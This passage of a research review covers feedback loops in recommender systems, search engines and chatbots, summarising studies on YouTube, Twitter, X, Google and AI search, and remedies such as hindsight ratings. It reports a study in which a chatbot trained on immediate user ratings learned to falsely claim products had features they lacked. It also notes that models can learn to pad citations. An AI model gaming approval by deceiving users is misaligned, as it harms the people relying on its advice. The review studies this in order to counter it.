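Hussein, Juneja and Mitra (2020), in *Measuring Misinformation in Video Search Platforms*, ran a similar test on YouTube in mid-2019, using 150 accounts and five topics: the 9/11 attacks, "chemtrails" (the belief that aircraft secretly spray harmful chemicals), a flat earth, faked moon landings, and vaccines. Each account watched 20 popular videos on one topic. Depending on the account, the videos all promoted false claims about the topic, all debunked them, or all took no side.

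Across all topics combined, accounts that had watched videos promoting misinformation had more misinformation in their top five recommendations than the other accounts did. The effect was clearest for 9/11 and chemtrails. It was reversed for vaccines, where accounts that had watched anti-vaccine videos got more debunking videos than the others. Hussein and colleagues attribute this to YouTube's efforts to stop recommending anti-vaccine material. If they are right, a company can override the feedback loop on a topic it chooses to address. The effect was also reversed in the top five recommendations for flat earth, but not in the video that YouTube queued to play next.

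In *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021) returned to the same five topics in March 2021 and tested whether accurate videos could undo the change. In each of 50 runs, ten per topic, an automated account watched 40 videos that promoted a false claim and then 40 that debunked it. The researchers scored recommended videos as 1 if they promoted misinformation, −1 if they debunked it and 0 otherwise.

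| Topic | Average score at the start | After 40 promoting videos | After 40 debunking videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.07 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Moon landing | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.42 |
| Vaccines | −0.10 | 0.04 | −0.37 |

YouTube's recommendations got significantly worse after the videos promoting misinformation on only two topics, 9/11 and vaccines. For 9/11, the share of recommendations that promoted misinformation rose from 14% to 43%, then fell to 13% after the debunking videos. For vaccines, it rose from 2% to 13%, then fell to zero. Search results did not shift towards misinformation on any topic.

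The study's design may exaggerate the reversal. The researchers recorded the recommendations shown beside a video that promoted the false claim for the first two measurements, but beside one that debunked it for the last. A debunking video probably leads to recommendations for other debunking videos even on an account with no history. Playing the same video for all three measurements would have been a fairer test.

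Tomlein and colleagues found no significant overall improvement in misinformation on YouTube since 2019, although they had expected one because YouTube had promised to reduce it. Recommendations had improved for the moon landing and worsened for vaccines. Some changes had causes outside the algorithm, such as the many new vaccine videos prompted by the pandemic and a song by Lana Del Rey with "Chemtrails" in its title. A rise or fall between two audits is therefore weak evidence that feedback made a bias grow or shrink.

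*It is just a flu* (2020) followed chains of YouTube recommendations using a browser with no viewing history. Within five steps of a video about vaccines, 0.7% of the videos encountered were pseudoscientific, compared with 3.1% within five steps of a video about the flat earth. In most cases, a viewing history changed how much pseudoscience YouTube recommended.

### What Twitter's users engaged with and what they wanted

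The misinformation audits used scripted accounts, so they could not measure what users wanted. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) asked 806 Twitter users about this in February 2023. Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as replying to a tweet or lingering on it for two minutes. The researchers collected the first ten tweets this ranking would have shown each person and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then judged all of them in random order.

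The table shows the effect of engagement ranking compared with chronological order, in standard deviations, which measure how widely tweets in the chronological feed varied. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.24 moves the average tweet from the 50th percentile of scores in the chronological feed to about the 59th, and an effect of 0.75 moves it to about the 77th.

| What participants reported | All tweets | Political tweets |
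|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Partisanship of the tweet | not asked | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the reader's political opponents | not asked | +0.24 |
| Reader's opinion of those opponents | not asked | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | not asked | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

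Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking than with chronological order. Study participants also slightly preferred the tweets that engagement ranking chose overall, but they valued its political tweets less than those they would have seen in chronological order. Engagement was therefore a poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted.

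Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each participant from the ten tweets that person most wanted to see out of the 20 or so collected. It contained less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility than the engagement ranking, and more happiness. However, partisanship and hostility fell almost entirely because the feed dropped tweets by the participant's opponents and attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on opponents stayed about as common, and the new feed did not significantly change how participants felt about either side. Ranking by stated preference could therefore make a feed both more pleasant and more one-sided. The researchers found that breaking ties in favour of tweets without hostility could avoid some of this one-sidedness.

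The third feed drew on only about 20 tweets, and engagement ranking had already picked half of them. With a larger supply, it might have included civil tweets from opponents that people were glad to read. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users as a whole. The algorithm also has some influence on a chronological feed, because people tend to follow accounts that the ranking has shown them.

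Nobody in this study judged whether the tweets were true, and people can want to see false posts, not just click on them. If parents ranked posts about sugar by what they wanted to see, the quarrels might disappear while the posts that blame sugar stayed.

### Does YouTube push people further than they would go?

Audits with scripted accounts do not show whether recommendations lead real people to watch videos they would not have chosen themselves. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) studied this question in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, using viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans. They picked 125 histories, 93 of them from people whose news viewing was mostly far-right, and gave each history to four automated accounts.

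All four accounts watched the same first 60 videos as the real person. One then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations. Of these three, one played whatever YouTube queued next, one chose at random from the list beside the video, and one chose at random from the homepage. On average, the accounts that followed YouTube watched less partisan videos than the real person did. The difference was small for centrists and large for the heaviest viewers of far-right channels. The videos also did not become more extreme the longer an account followed the recommendations.

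The researchers also tested how quickly YouTube's recommendations change when an account's viewing habits change. When an account switched from far-right to centrist videos, far-right videos disappeared from the recommendations beside the video after about 30 more views. A few remained on the homepage even after 90, and the homepage changed more slowly if the account had a longer history of watching far-right videos.

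Much of the apparent conflict between these results and the misinformation audits comes from the choice of baseline. In the 9/11 runs by Tomlein and colleagues, misinformation rose from 14% of recommendations to 43%, so YouTube amplified it compared with what a new account saw. But every video the account had just watched was misinformation, so 43% was moderate compared with its own viewing. Almost any recommender that offers some variety will look moderate compared with a viewer who watches only one thing.

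A feedback loop also depends on how the viewer came to want those videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues treat the real person's viewing as an expression of preference, but earlier recommendations may have helped form that preference. Their experiment can't detect this because every comparison starts from an existing viewing history. It also measured the political slant of channels, so it can't show whether YouTube's suggestions were more or less accurate than what people chose.

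Chen, Nyhan and colleagues (2022), in *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users*, studied how people reach extremist YouTube channels and "alternative" ones, which present discredited views as unfairly marginalised. They recorded the browsing of 1,181 Americans in the second half of 2020, including the recommendations YouTube showed them. A small group who scored high on measures of gender and racial resentment did most of the viewing of these channels. These viewers often subscribed to the channels or arrived through links on other sites. Only 3% of people who subscribed to none of the channels watched a video from one because of a recommendation.

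This is strong evidence against the idea that YouTube was routinely leading ordinary viewers to extremist channels in 2020, but it does not show that few viewers were led there. Chen and colleagues call their figure a lower bound, and 3% of 100 million viewers would be 3 million people. YouTube had also changed its recommender in 2019 to show less borderline material. If the old version had led people to extremist channels, a log from 2020 would record them as existing subscribers who sought those channels out. Hosseinmardi and colleagues note that nobody can now recreate the old version to test this.

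### Experiments that changed people's feeds

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether video recommendations change political opinions. In four experiments with nearly 9,000 people, they manipulated recommendations to create the "filter bubbles" and "rabbit holes" that critics describe. Participants used a video site the researchers had built and watched for 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had little effect on their political opinions.

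One session of slanted videos therefore does little to change most people's political opinions. The effect of hundreds of sessions is harder to infer. If each session moved a person's opinion by 0.1 points on a 100-point scale, few experiments could detect the change. Over 200 sessions, the changes would add up to 20 points if none of them faded, but each might just as well fade by the next morning.

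Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election lasted longer. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave consenting users a chronological feed for three months. The change had no significant effect on how much they disliked the other party, their views on political issues or their political knowledge. The chronological feed also showed them more posts from untrustworthy sources than the companies' ranking did. In a companion experiment, the same team removed reshared posts from Facebook feeds. People saw less political news, including less from untrustworthy sources, but their opinions did not detectably change.

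More recent experiments on X (formerly Twitter) did find effects. In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a language model to identify posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes. For ten days they moved such posts up or down in the feeds of about 1,250 volunteers. Feelings towards the other party shifted by about two points on a 100-point scale, becoming warmer when people saw fewer of these posts and colder when they saw more.

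An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain thinks this helps to reconcile the earlier results, since changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while changing the amount of hostility has a measurable effect. The expert also advises caution because the experiment took place during the most heated stage of the 2024 US election, among people whose feeds were already full of politics. The result fits well with the Twitter audit. In the audit, engagement ranking selected more hostile tweets, and in the experiment, hostile posts made people like their opponents less. But Piccardi and colleagues chose how far to move the posts, so the two-point shift does not estimate the effect of X's own ranking.

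For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned active American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched from the chronological feed to the ranked one engaged more, and their opinions became more conservative on matters such as the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching the other way had no comparable effect. Neither switch significantly changed which party people identified with or how they felt about the other side.

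The accounts people followed seem to explain this. The ranked feed promoted conservative posts, which led users to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after they left the ranked feed. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a complete loop, because the system's choices changed the data that determine what users see later. It does not establish whether the lean then grows from one round to the next. A move towards conservative opinions is also not an error in itself, although a feed that favours one side does not select posts impartially.

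The lasting effect on follows suggests another way to explain the Facebook and Instagram results. Guess and colleagues turned ranking off for people who were already used to it. If a ranked feed influences people mostly early on, by changing which accounts they follow, then turning it off later would reveal little. The platforms differ in many ways, so this is only a possible explanation, but finding no effect from turning ranking off does not rule out an earlier effect from turning it on.

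### What the experiments measured

Studies find larger effects on what people see than on what they think, as would be expected if each step of a feedback loop passes on only part of the change it receives.

The topic also matters. Most of these experiments asked about parties, politicians and policies, on which many adults have firm views and plenty of other sources of information. A parent's belief about sugar may be easier to change, because the parent has thought about it less and nobody is campaigning on the other side. The political results are therefore weak evidence for or against an effect on factual errors. A better test would randomise what people see about an unfamiliar factual question and check their beliefs some months later.

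### Effects on everyone at once

A randomised experiment compares users of the same platform, so it misses any effect common to both groups. Suppose engagement ranking promotes angry posts and writers respond by producing more of them. People with chronological feeds follow many of the same writers, so their feeds become angrier too. If angry posts rise from 20% to 30% of all posts, and to 35% of posts in ranked feeds, an experiment will measure a difference of 5 percentage points, although the full effect is 15.

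Milli and colleagues raise this problem about their own audit and the Facebook and Instagram experiments, since ranking may have changed what people write, and therefore what a chronological feed contains. An experiment could also underestimate the benefit of ranking. If a platform demotes false posts and people stop writing them, a chronological feed will improve as well.

Retraining creates the same difficulty. When a few thousand people get a different feed, their reactions are a tiny share of the data from hundreds of millions of users, so the next version of the model is almost the same for everyone. To find out whether a bias grows with each round of retraining, a platform could run the comparison suggested earlier for the sugar chatbot, but it would need large groups of users with few links to each other, such as people in different countries, and a separate model for each group. Outside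 researchers cannot do this without the company's help.

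## What studies of web search have found

Unlike a feed, a search engine starts with a query the user types, and the wording can already contain an opinion. A parent who suspects sugar may search for "why sugar makes children hyper". The engine finds pages that match those words, the parent clicks on one that is near the top or sounds right, and the engine records the click. If clicks like this help decide what the next parent sees, they create a feedback loop.

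Outside researchers can test most of these steps, because they can assign queries, alter a page of results and record what people click. The exception is the step from clicks to ranking, which happens inside the search company. Most of the public evidence on that step comes from *United States v. Google*, an antitrust case in which Google had to disclose internal documents.

### Yes-or-no medical questions

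*Beliefs and Biases in Web Search* (White, 2013) was an early study that directly measured bias in users, results and clicks together. It looked at yes-or-no health questions and treated the consensus of physicians as the correct answer. It combined a survey about people's past searches, human labelling of the results a search engine returned, and a large-scale analysis of the engine's logs.

Searchers favoured positive information over negative more than the physicians' answers justified. The engine also strongly favoured one answer, usually "yes", whether or not it was true. Around half of the answers that searchers settled on were wrong, about the same as a coin toss. Searching may still have helped, since people tend to look up questions they find hard, and some may have started with worse guesses.

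The comparison with physicians matters because it shows whether the search engine was biased towards "yes" or most of the questions had "yes" as the right answer. If the right answer is "yes" for 50 of 100 questions, but the top results support "yes" for 75, at least 25 of those 75 answers must be wrong.

The skew could arise without any feedback from clicks. People who think a disease causes a symptom write pages about it, while few people publish a page about a symptom the disease does not cause. A query that names the disease and the symptom will then mostly match pages that link them. White's study looked at a single point in time, so it can't distinguish this explanation from one in which earlier clicks had moved the positive pages up the rankings.

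White's follow-up, *Belief Dynamics in Web Search* (2014), measured beliefs before and after a search. The questions were again medical, such as whether congestive heart failure is a heart attack, but this time the set was balanced. Searching changed people's beliefs only slightly, though their beliefs influenced which results they chose. White points out that such choices, added up over many searchers, can skew a ranking that learns from them.

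White and Horvitz's *Belief Dynamics and Biases in Web Search* compared people's beliefs about whether treatments work with Cochrane reviews of medical trials. It found evidence of confirmation bias and of anchoring, in which people start from their first belief and adjust it too little. If beliefs change this little, one search is unlikely to make most people much more wrong. But it will also leave most existing mistakes in place, and those mistakes will influence what people search for and click on next.

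### Queries that already contain an answer

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, studied how search queries help to preserve mistaken beliefs. People's beliefs influence the words they search for, and search algorithms return results as narrow as those words, so people revise their beliefs less than they might have. They tested this in 21 studies, 14 of which were preregistered. Price (2025), in *Journal Article*, gives a total of 9,906 participants.

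The effect appeared for health, financial and political topics, on Google and on ChatGPT, and it extended to choices with real consequences. Prompting people to allow for how narrow their own searches were helped only a little. The researchers then built a search engine and an AI chatbot that could return broader results than the query called for. People who got the broader results changed their beliefs more. Since the researchers controlled what each person saw, this is good evidence that narrow results had helped keep beliefs in place.

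People also rated the broader results about as useful as the narrow ones. A company could therefore broaden its results without annoying users, but the ratings alone would give it no reason to do so.

However, people who change their minds do not always become more accurate. A parent who searches for "sugar hyperactivity myth" is already right that sugar doesn't cause hyperactivity, and broader results would include pages that blame sugar. Leung told Biz New Orleans (*Tulane Study Reveals Online Searches Reinforce Bias*) that the team still needs to find out when broadening results could expose people to more inaccurate content.

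A search engine can produce this effect without any tendency to flatter, because matching the words in a query can happen to select evidence that fits the user's guess. Similar selection caused the harm in the Bayesian models of agreeable chatbots.

Narrow queries also affect what the engine can learn from clicks, because they sort people by what they believe. Suppose an engine gives equal prominence to an article that blames sugar and one that explains the trials. Suppose also that parents who already blame sugar click on the first article 70% of the time, and other parents 30% of the time.

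| Query | Searchers who already blame sugar | Clicks that go to the article blaming sugar |
|---|---|---|
| "why sugar makes children hyper" | 80% | 62% |
| "sugar and behaviour trials" | 30% | 42% |

A search engine that ranked the results for each query by the clicks they received for that query would show one group the false article first and the other group the accurate one. Both groups would appear satisfied, even though nobody's tastes had changed.

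### Searching to check a false story

Teachers of media literacy often advise people to search online when they doubt a story. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2023) tested this advice in *Online Searches to Evaluate Misinformation Can Increase its Perceived Veracity* and found that searching can make people more likely to believe false stories. Scimex's *Fact checking fake news may make you believe it* reports that 3,006 people rated the accuracy of recently published news stories. Those encouraged to search were 19% more likely to rate a false story as true than those who did not search. Four repetitions gave consistent results.

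The 19% is a relative increase. If 30 of every 100 people would have believed a false story without searching, about 36 would believe it after being encouraged to search. The change is modest, but searching to check a story is meant to make people less likely to believe falsehoods.

The increase was concentrated among people whose searches returned lower-quality information. One reason for such results is that false stories are often new. Reliable outlets may not have covered them yet, so the pages that match best are the ones that repeat them. Researchers call this gap in coverage a *data void*. Pasting a headline into the search box can make the results worse, because it favours pages that contain that headline. If five sites have copied a story about a school that banned sugar and saw its pupils calm down, a reader who finds all five may count them as five confirmations, although they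 have only one origin.

The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence for the overall effect, because Aslett and colleagues randomised who was encouraged to search but not the quality of the results. People who got poor results may have typed different queries or been more willing to believe the story anyway.

Searching made falsehoods more convincing, but Aslett and colleagues also found consistent evidence that it increased belief in true stories from low-quality sources. The evidence was inconsistent for true stories from mainstream sources. Finding other pages that carry a story may make an unfamiliar outlet seem more trustworthy, whether or not the story is true.

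This result appears to conflict with White's finding that searching barely changes beliefs. The type of question may explain the difference. Many people have some idea of whether heart failure is a heart attack, but hardly anyone has a settled view of a story published yesterday, so a few search results can shift their beliefs about it further. If so, search can do the most damage on new claims, where an engine also has the fewest past clicks to learn from.

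### Users' clicks were more partisan than Google's results

The studies described so far looked at particular questions or stories, but Robertson, Green and colleagues (2023), in *Users choose to engage with more partisan news*, recorded what people saw and clicked in ordinary use of Google around the American elections of 2018 and 2020. Northeastern University reports that the data covered 102,114 search results for 275 people in the first wave and 226,035 results for 418 people in the second. According to Nature Asia, the researchers scored each news source by which political groups tended to share it, and compared the scores with participants' politics.

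People's politics had only a small and inconsistent relationship with how much partisan and unreliable news appeared in their Google results. This is evidence against filter bubbles, which would have given strong partisans results that matched their politics. Politics had a more consistent relationship with the results people chose to follow. Unreliable news also made up a larger share of the links people followed than of the results they were shown, and the gap was largest among strongly right-wing users.

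Tech Policy Press' *Strong Republicans Asymmetrically Select Into Echo Chambers When Searching Google, Researchers Conclude* quotes the researchers' view that Google led people to little unreliable news compared with other routes, such as going straight to a favourite site. YouTube browsing logs show a similar pattern, with most viewers of extremist channels already subscribing to them or arriving through links elsewhere.

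A balanced average across hundreds of thousands of search results contradicts the experiments on narrow queries less than it might seem to, because a small number of loaded queries could still return one-sided pages. Most searches are not attempts to settle a disputed question, and someone who types a candidate's name reveals less about their views than someone who types an accusation against that candidate. The average is also based on scores for whole news sources, so it cannot show whether a particular article was accurate.

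In both waves, Google's results were less partisan and more reliable than the sources people clicked on. If Google had simply promoted whatever people clicked, the feedback loop should have moved its results towards those sources. Clicks from left and right may partly cancel out when a search engine pools them, or something else in the ranking may limit the shift. The two waves had different samples, so comparing them can't show whether the gap between results and clicks was closing.

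### What Google does with clicks

Google's engineers have relied heavily on clicks. The engineer Eric Lehman wrote "We do not understand documents. We fake it" on a slide for a 2016 staff meeting, according to Search Engine Land's *7 must-see Google Search ranking documents in antitrust trial exhibits*. The notes explain that Google watched how people reacted to a page, assumed the page was good if they reacted well, and used what it had learned to serve the next person.

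Google's Navboost is one system that does this. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) describes it as a kind of giant table that collects data on queries and the web results people clicked. Google trains it on 13 months of data from users worldwide, which is as much as Microsoft's Bing receives in over 17 years. A larger dataset called Glue includes the Navboost data and adds other behaviour, such as hovering over a result, time spent on the results page, and the use of maps or images.

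A click does not always mean that the user liked the page. Hyung-Jin Kim, a Google engineer who worked on Navboost for many years, described Google's signals in the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim*, notes that became a trial exhibit. He said the click signal historically measured how long someone stayed on a page before going back to the results. This filters out misleading titles, but it still measures satisfaction rather than correctness. A parent who opens the article on the sugar trials, reads that they found no effect and leaves after ten seconds may have been convinced, bored or annoyed, and the log looks the same in each case.

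Google's staff knew about such problems. In a 2018 presentation quoted by Search Engine Land, they called the link between users' behaviour and the quality of results "tenuous". In another, they noted that someone who clicks on three results has probably found three bad ones. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Doc* (2025) describes an exhibit on an early signal that compared how often people saw a link with how often they clicked it. Position bias distorted the signal, so Google had to develop a correction.

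Clicks are also only one of several inputs to Google's rankings. Trial slides from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) list several ranking systems that Google adjusted using scores from paid human raters. One of them, RankEmbedBERT, is trained on both click logs and raters' scores. Kim also described a page-quality score, meant to measure how trustworthy a page is, which depends mostly on the site and changes little from query to query. Google started its page-quality team about 17 years before the call, when "content farms" were paying students 50 cents an article to write thousands on each topic.

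A score like this can restrain a loop that runs on clicks, because it does not rise just because people like what they read. How much it helps depends on its weight. Suppose the article that blames sugar gets 62% of the clicks, as in the earlier example, and the accurate one gets 38%. The accurate article is on a well-regarded medical site with a quality score of 0.70, and the other is on a site that scores 0.40. If the engine takes a weighted average of click share and quality, the order depends on the weights:

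| Weight on clicks | Accurate article | Article that blames sugar |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| 50% | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 60% | 0.51 | 0.53 |
| 80% | 0.44 | 0.58 |

The accurate article loses its lead when clicks make up more than about 56% of the total. Google's real formula is far more complicated, and it isn't clear from the published records how much weight it gives clicks. A site-level score can also rate a mistaken page on a famous site above a careful page on an obscure one.

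Kim said that engineers set the curves and thresholds for most signals by hand so that they could find and fix problems. The loop is therefore less automatic than in a system that retrains without supervision on clicks on its own results. People can step in when they notice a bad result, although they may not notice one that reflects a widely shared misconception.

The court records show that Google uses clicks in ranking results, but not whether this makes the results more or less accurate. The judge had to decide whether user data had given Google an unfair advantage over its rivals, and concluded that the data improved search quality at every stage. The data probably improves accuracy too when users can easily check what they find. But Google measured quality largely through raters' scores, averaged over all kinds of queries. That average could rise even if answers got worse for the few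 questions on which users prefer an error. To test for this, Google would have to rank results for the same factual queries with and without click data and have experts check their accuracy.

Other search engines may soon learn from the same clicks. The court ordered Google to share, at least twice, the user data behind Glue and RankEmbed with qualified competitors, but not the raters' scores. A competitor whose own rating data is poor would receive the satisfaction signal without Google's main check on it. Privacy filters could also remove the rarest queries, including many about unusual illnesses. When Google shared search data under European rules, its filters excluded 99% of queries.

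Google has appealed. In May, MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026) reported that Google had not yet had to hand over any data because the licence terms and privacy safeguards were still unsettled. Both sides asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

### Why varied queries help less popular pages

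Direct evidence shows that beliefs shape queries, that results can shift or preserve beliefs, that users tend to choose the more partisan of the results they are shown, and that clicks feed into ranking. Few studies have tracked the whole process over repeated cycles, but researchers can instead look for the pattern that many cycles should have produced.

Early critics of search engines expected a few popular sites to monopolise web traffic. Engines ranked pages partly by how many other pages linked to them, so when people found the top pages and some of them added links, those pages would rise even higher. Fortunato, Flammini and colleagues (2006) checked this prediction against web traffic data in *Topical Interests and the Mitigation of Search Engine Bias* and found that popular sites received far less traffic than it implied.

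They attributed this to people searching for different things. If everyone typed the same query, the same few pages would come first every time. But a query about sugar and birthday parties might match only 50 pages, and the most popular pages on the web would probably not be among them. A page that ranks millionth overall can come first in such a small group. When they included users' varied interests in their model, it predicted the traffic accurately.

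The study measured traffic rather than whether pages were correct, and it concerned an older web in which links mattered more. It also shows only that the loop does not concentrate attention across the web as a whole. A page with an early lead could still keep it within a single query. The variety of queries that protects little-known pages helps them whether they are right or wrong, and it can also give people with opposite beliefs separate results.

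### Answers in place of links

A chatbot that searches the web reads the pages itself and writes one answer, often with citations. The user no longer compares ten titles, so the system chooses the sources instead. People also tend to ask a chatbot full questions, which reveal more of what they think than a few keywords do.

Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested whether conversational search encourages *selective exposure*, or seeking out information that supports one's own view. Participants researched disputed public issues, such as health care, with either a conventional search engine or a conversational one. Those who used the conversational system asked more biased questions. In another experiment, the researchers gave the chatbot an opinion, and people's questions became more biased when that opinion matched their own.

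This is the same step from belief to query that Leung and Urminsky studied, but here it can repeat within a few minutes, as it did in the simulated conversations with agreeable chatbots. Both experiments lasted only one session, though, and covered topics on which people held opinions rather than being plainly mistaken. Neither experiment involved training the chatbot on what its users had asked or liked.

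Experiments with factual tasks distinguish satisfaction from accuracy more clearly. In *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025), Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues asked people to research and compare products with either a conventional search engine or one built on a language model. People who used the language model finished faster, typed fewer queries and reported a more satisfying experience. They chose about as accurately as the others when the model's information was reliable, but they tended to rely on it even when it was wrong.

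Citations let users check an answer, but users may reward answers for having citations without checking them. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected more than 24,000 conversations for *Search Arena*, a public site where people put a question to two search-equipped models and could vote for the better answer. In the roughly 12,000 votes they analysed, people tended to prefer answers with more citations, even when the cited pages did not directly support the claims. People also generally preferred answers that cited community-driven platforms.

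Developers use votes like these to train reward models. A developer who trained on them without checking the sources could teach a model to add citations instead of finding better evidence. The votes can't prove that people preferred the answers because of the citations, since answers with many citations may also be longer or more detailed. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) isolated the effect of citations on trust, though not on votes, by randomising the design of AI search answers. Adding links and citations made people trust the answers more, even when the citations were wrong or invented.

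A loop would also require users' reactions to reach the model that writes the answers, and there is little evidence on whether Google does this. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia found that Google does not use clicks to pre-train its Gemini models. The company had considered pre-training on search data but decided that the benefits did not justify the cost. It does use what a witness called "Search data" to train a model that helps write AI Overviews, the summaries that appear with its search results. The plaintiffs did not establish what kind of data that was, how much Google used, or how much difference it made.

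## Ways to weaken the loop and how well they work

The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the strengths of its steps, so halving any one of them halves the change that returns after each cycle. This doesn't help if users preferred the wrong answer before the system influenced them, so a company may need one remedy for the loop and another for the user satisfaction signal.

### Ratings that come after the outcome

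One way to improve a satisfaction signal is to collect it after users know how things turned out. That can take months, so *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated the outcomes instead. Its chatbot advised shoppers who were choosing between three products and had a requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. Only the chatbot could see every product's features. Buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1, buying nothing scored 0, and buying a suitable product scored up to 1, with the full mark for the cheapest suitable one.

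A larger language model played the shoppers during training. When it rated conversations as soon as they ended, satisfaction rose but the benefit to shoppers fell below zero, because the chatbot learned to claim that products had features they lacked. In the alternative method, the larger model simulated what the shopper would buy and whether the purchase would meet the shopper's requirement before rating the conversation. Satisfaction and benefit then both rose.

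The method works because an immediate rating depends on what the user expects, and a chatbot can raise expectations by exaggerating. Exaggerating can't improve the simulated outcome if the simulation ignores the chatbot's claims. The simulation may contain errors, but they don't reward exaggeration.

Liang and colleagues then had 200 people each shop with one of two trained chatbots. Buyers learned whether their product met the requirement, everyone gave a second rating, and buyers could return the product.

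| Measure | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit to the shopper (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret (product returned) | 64% | 23% |

A company that compared only the chatbots' immediate ratings would have seen almost no difference, even though one chatbot left its users worse off on average than if they had bought nothing.

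This method suits shopping because product facts, such as whether a television has 8K resolution, can be checked. Even here, people who bought nothing received no new information, so they would not mark down a chatbot that wrongly talked them out of a good product. The benefit carried over only weakly to general sycophancy. On a separate test where lower is better, the model scored 0.685 before training, 0.700 after training on immediate ratings and 0.667 after training on hindsight ratings.

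There is a little evidence on how real users revise their ratings. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) had eight people rate their chatbot conversations for two weeks, and rate them again when an email arrived that seemed to be about the same subject. They collected 71 pairs of ratings, on average 44 hours apart. Trust changed in 40 pairs and fell in 32 of those. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then lowered the rating after learning that the policy no longer applied.

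Trust was the only one of five measures to change significantly (p = 0.045). Five independent tests would produce at least one such result by chance about 23% of the time, so this is weak evidence of a general pattern. The email also did not prove that anyone had acted on the chatbot's advice.

### Satisfied a year later and still mistaken

Delaying ratings helps only if the user's experience in the meantime exposes the error. Suppose a child has a wild week one week in four, whatever the child eats. If a parent cuts out sugar after a wild week, the next week will be calmer three times out of four, and the parent may well credit the chatbot that blamed sugar. A parent who read about the trials and changed nothing will see the same improvement, but has no reason to credit the chatbot. Delayed ratings would then favour the wrong answer. Advice to take antibiotics for a cold has the same advantage,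 since most colds clear up anyway.

Simulated outcomes could repeat the mistake. If the model that simulates them reproduces the popular belief that sugar makes children hyperactive, it will describe a calmer child, and the chatbot's bad advice will get a high hindsight rating.

The user's standards can also change in the meantime. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes judging a series of interactions by the preferences a person holds at the end of it. This would count later regret against a system, which ratings given during the conversation can't do. But if the system has changed those preferences, the person judges it by standards it helped create. For example, a parent who has become certain over a year that sugar is to blame will sincerely endorse every answer that led to that belief.

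### Surveys, experts and automatic checks

Surveys of considered preferences can correct for impulsive clicks, but few users answer them, so a platform may have to predict the other users' answers. At the platform that reported a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and real answers, the predictions explained only about 4% of the variation between users (0.2 squared), which makes them a weak and noisy training signal. Stated preferences can also be one-sided, as Milli and colleagues found when they ranked tweets by them.

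Satisfaction surveys are more useful when they ask for reasons. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026) describes a system that predicts how satisfied people are with AI summaries in search, and why. In one case, a user read a summary about conference posters for 42.6 seconds and then reworded the query. One version of the system inferred that the summary had not met the user's needs, but the user had ticked "Too Verbose" and left "Not What I Wanted" blank. A company that knew this could shorten the answer instead of replacing it. The reasons are still the user's opinion, though, and someone who believes a false answer has no cause to report it.

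Experts can judge correctness directly, but they are expensive, so it matters which answers they see. Suppose a chatbot gives a million answers a week, 500 of which repeat a particular medical error, and pharmacists check 1,000 answers at random each week. They would see the error about once a fortnight. They would find it much sooner if the company sent them answers to users who had stated a belief, or answers whose approval had jumped after an update. Expert verdicts could also provide the labels needed to penalise a model for agreeing with false beliefs.

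Automatic checks cost far less where they apply. A computer can run a program's tests, redo a calculation or compare a train time with the timetable, and the result doesn't depend on whether the user is pleased. For the sugar question, software could confirm that a cited trial exists, but would have more trouble determining whether the trial was typical of the research. A developer who combines automatic checks with approval ratings may therefore get a model that is accurate on code and arithmetic but still sycophantic about everything else.

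### Random exposure and reweighted clicks

Other remedies address gaps in what a ranking system learns. The simplest is to show some items at random. In the earlier example, where two articles competed for one place, the site measured article B's click rate at 5% after 20 views and never showed it again. Suppose B's true rate is 12% and A's is 10%. If the site picks an article at random for 5% of its 1,000 daily visitors, about 25 people a day see B. On average, B's measured rate passes 10% after 50 such views, or two days, although bad luck could delay this. Switching to B then gains the site 20 clicks a day. If B's true rate were 8% instead, the site would lose half a click a day by showing articles at random.

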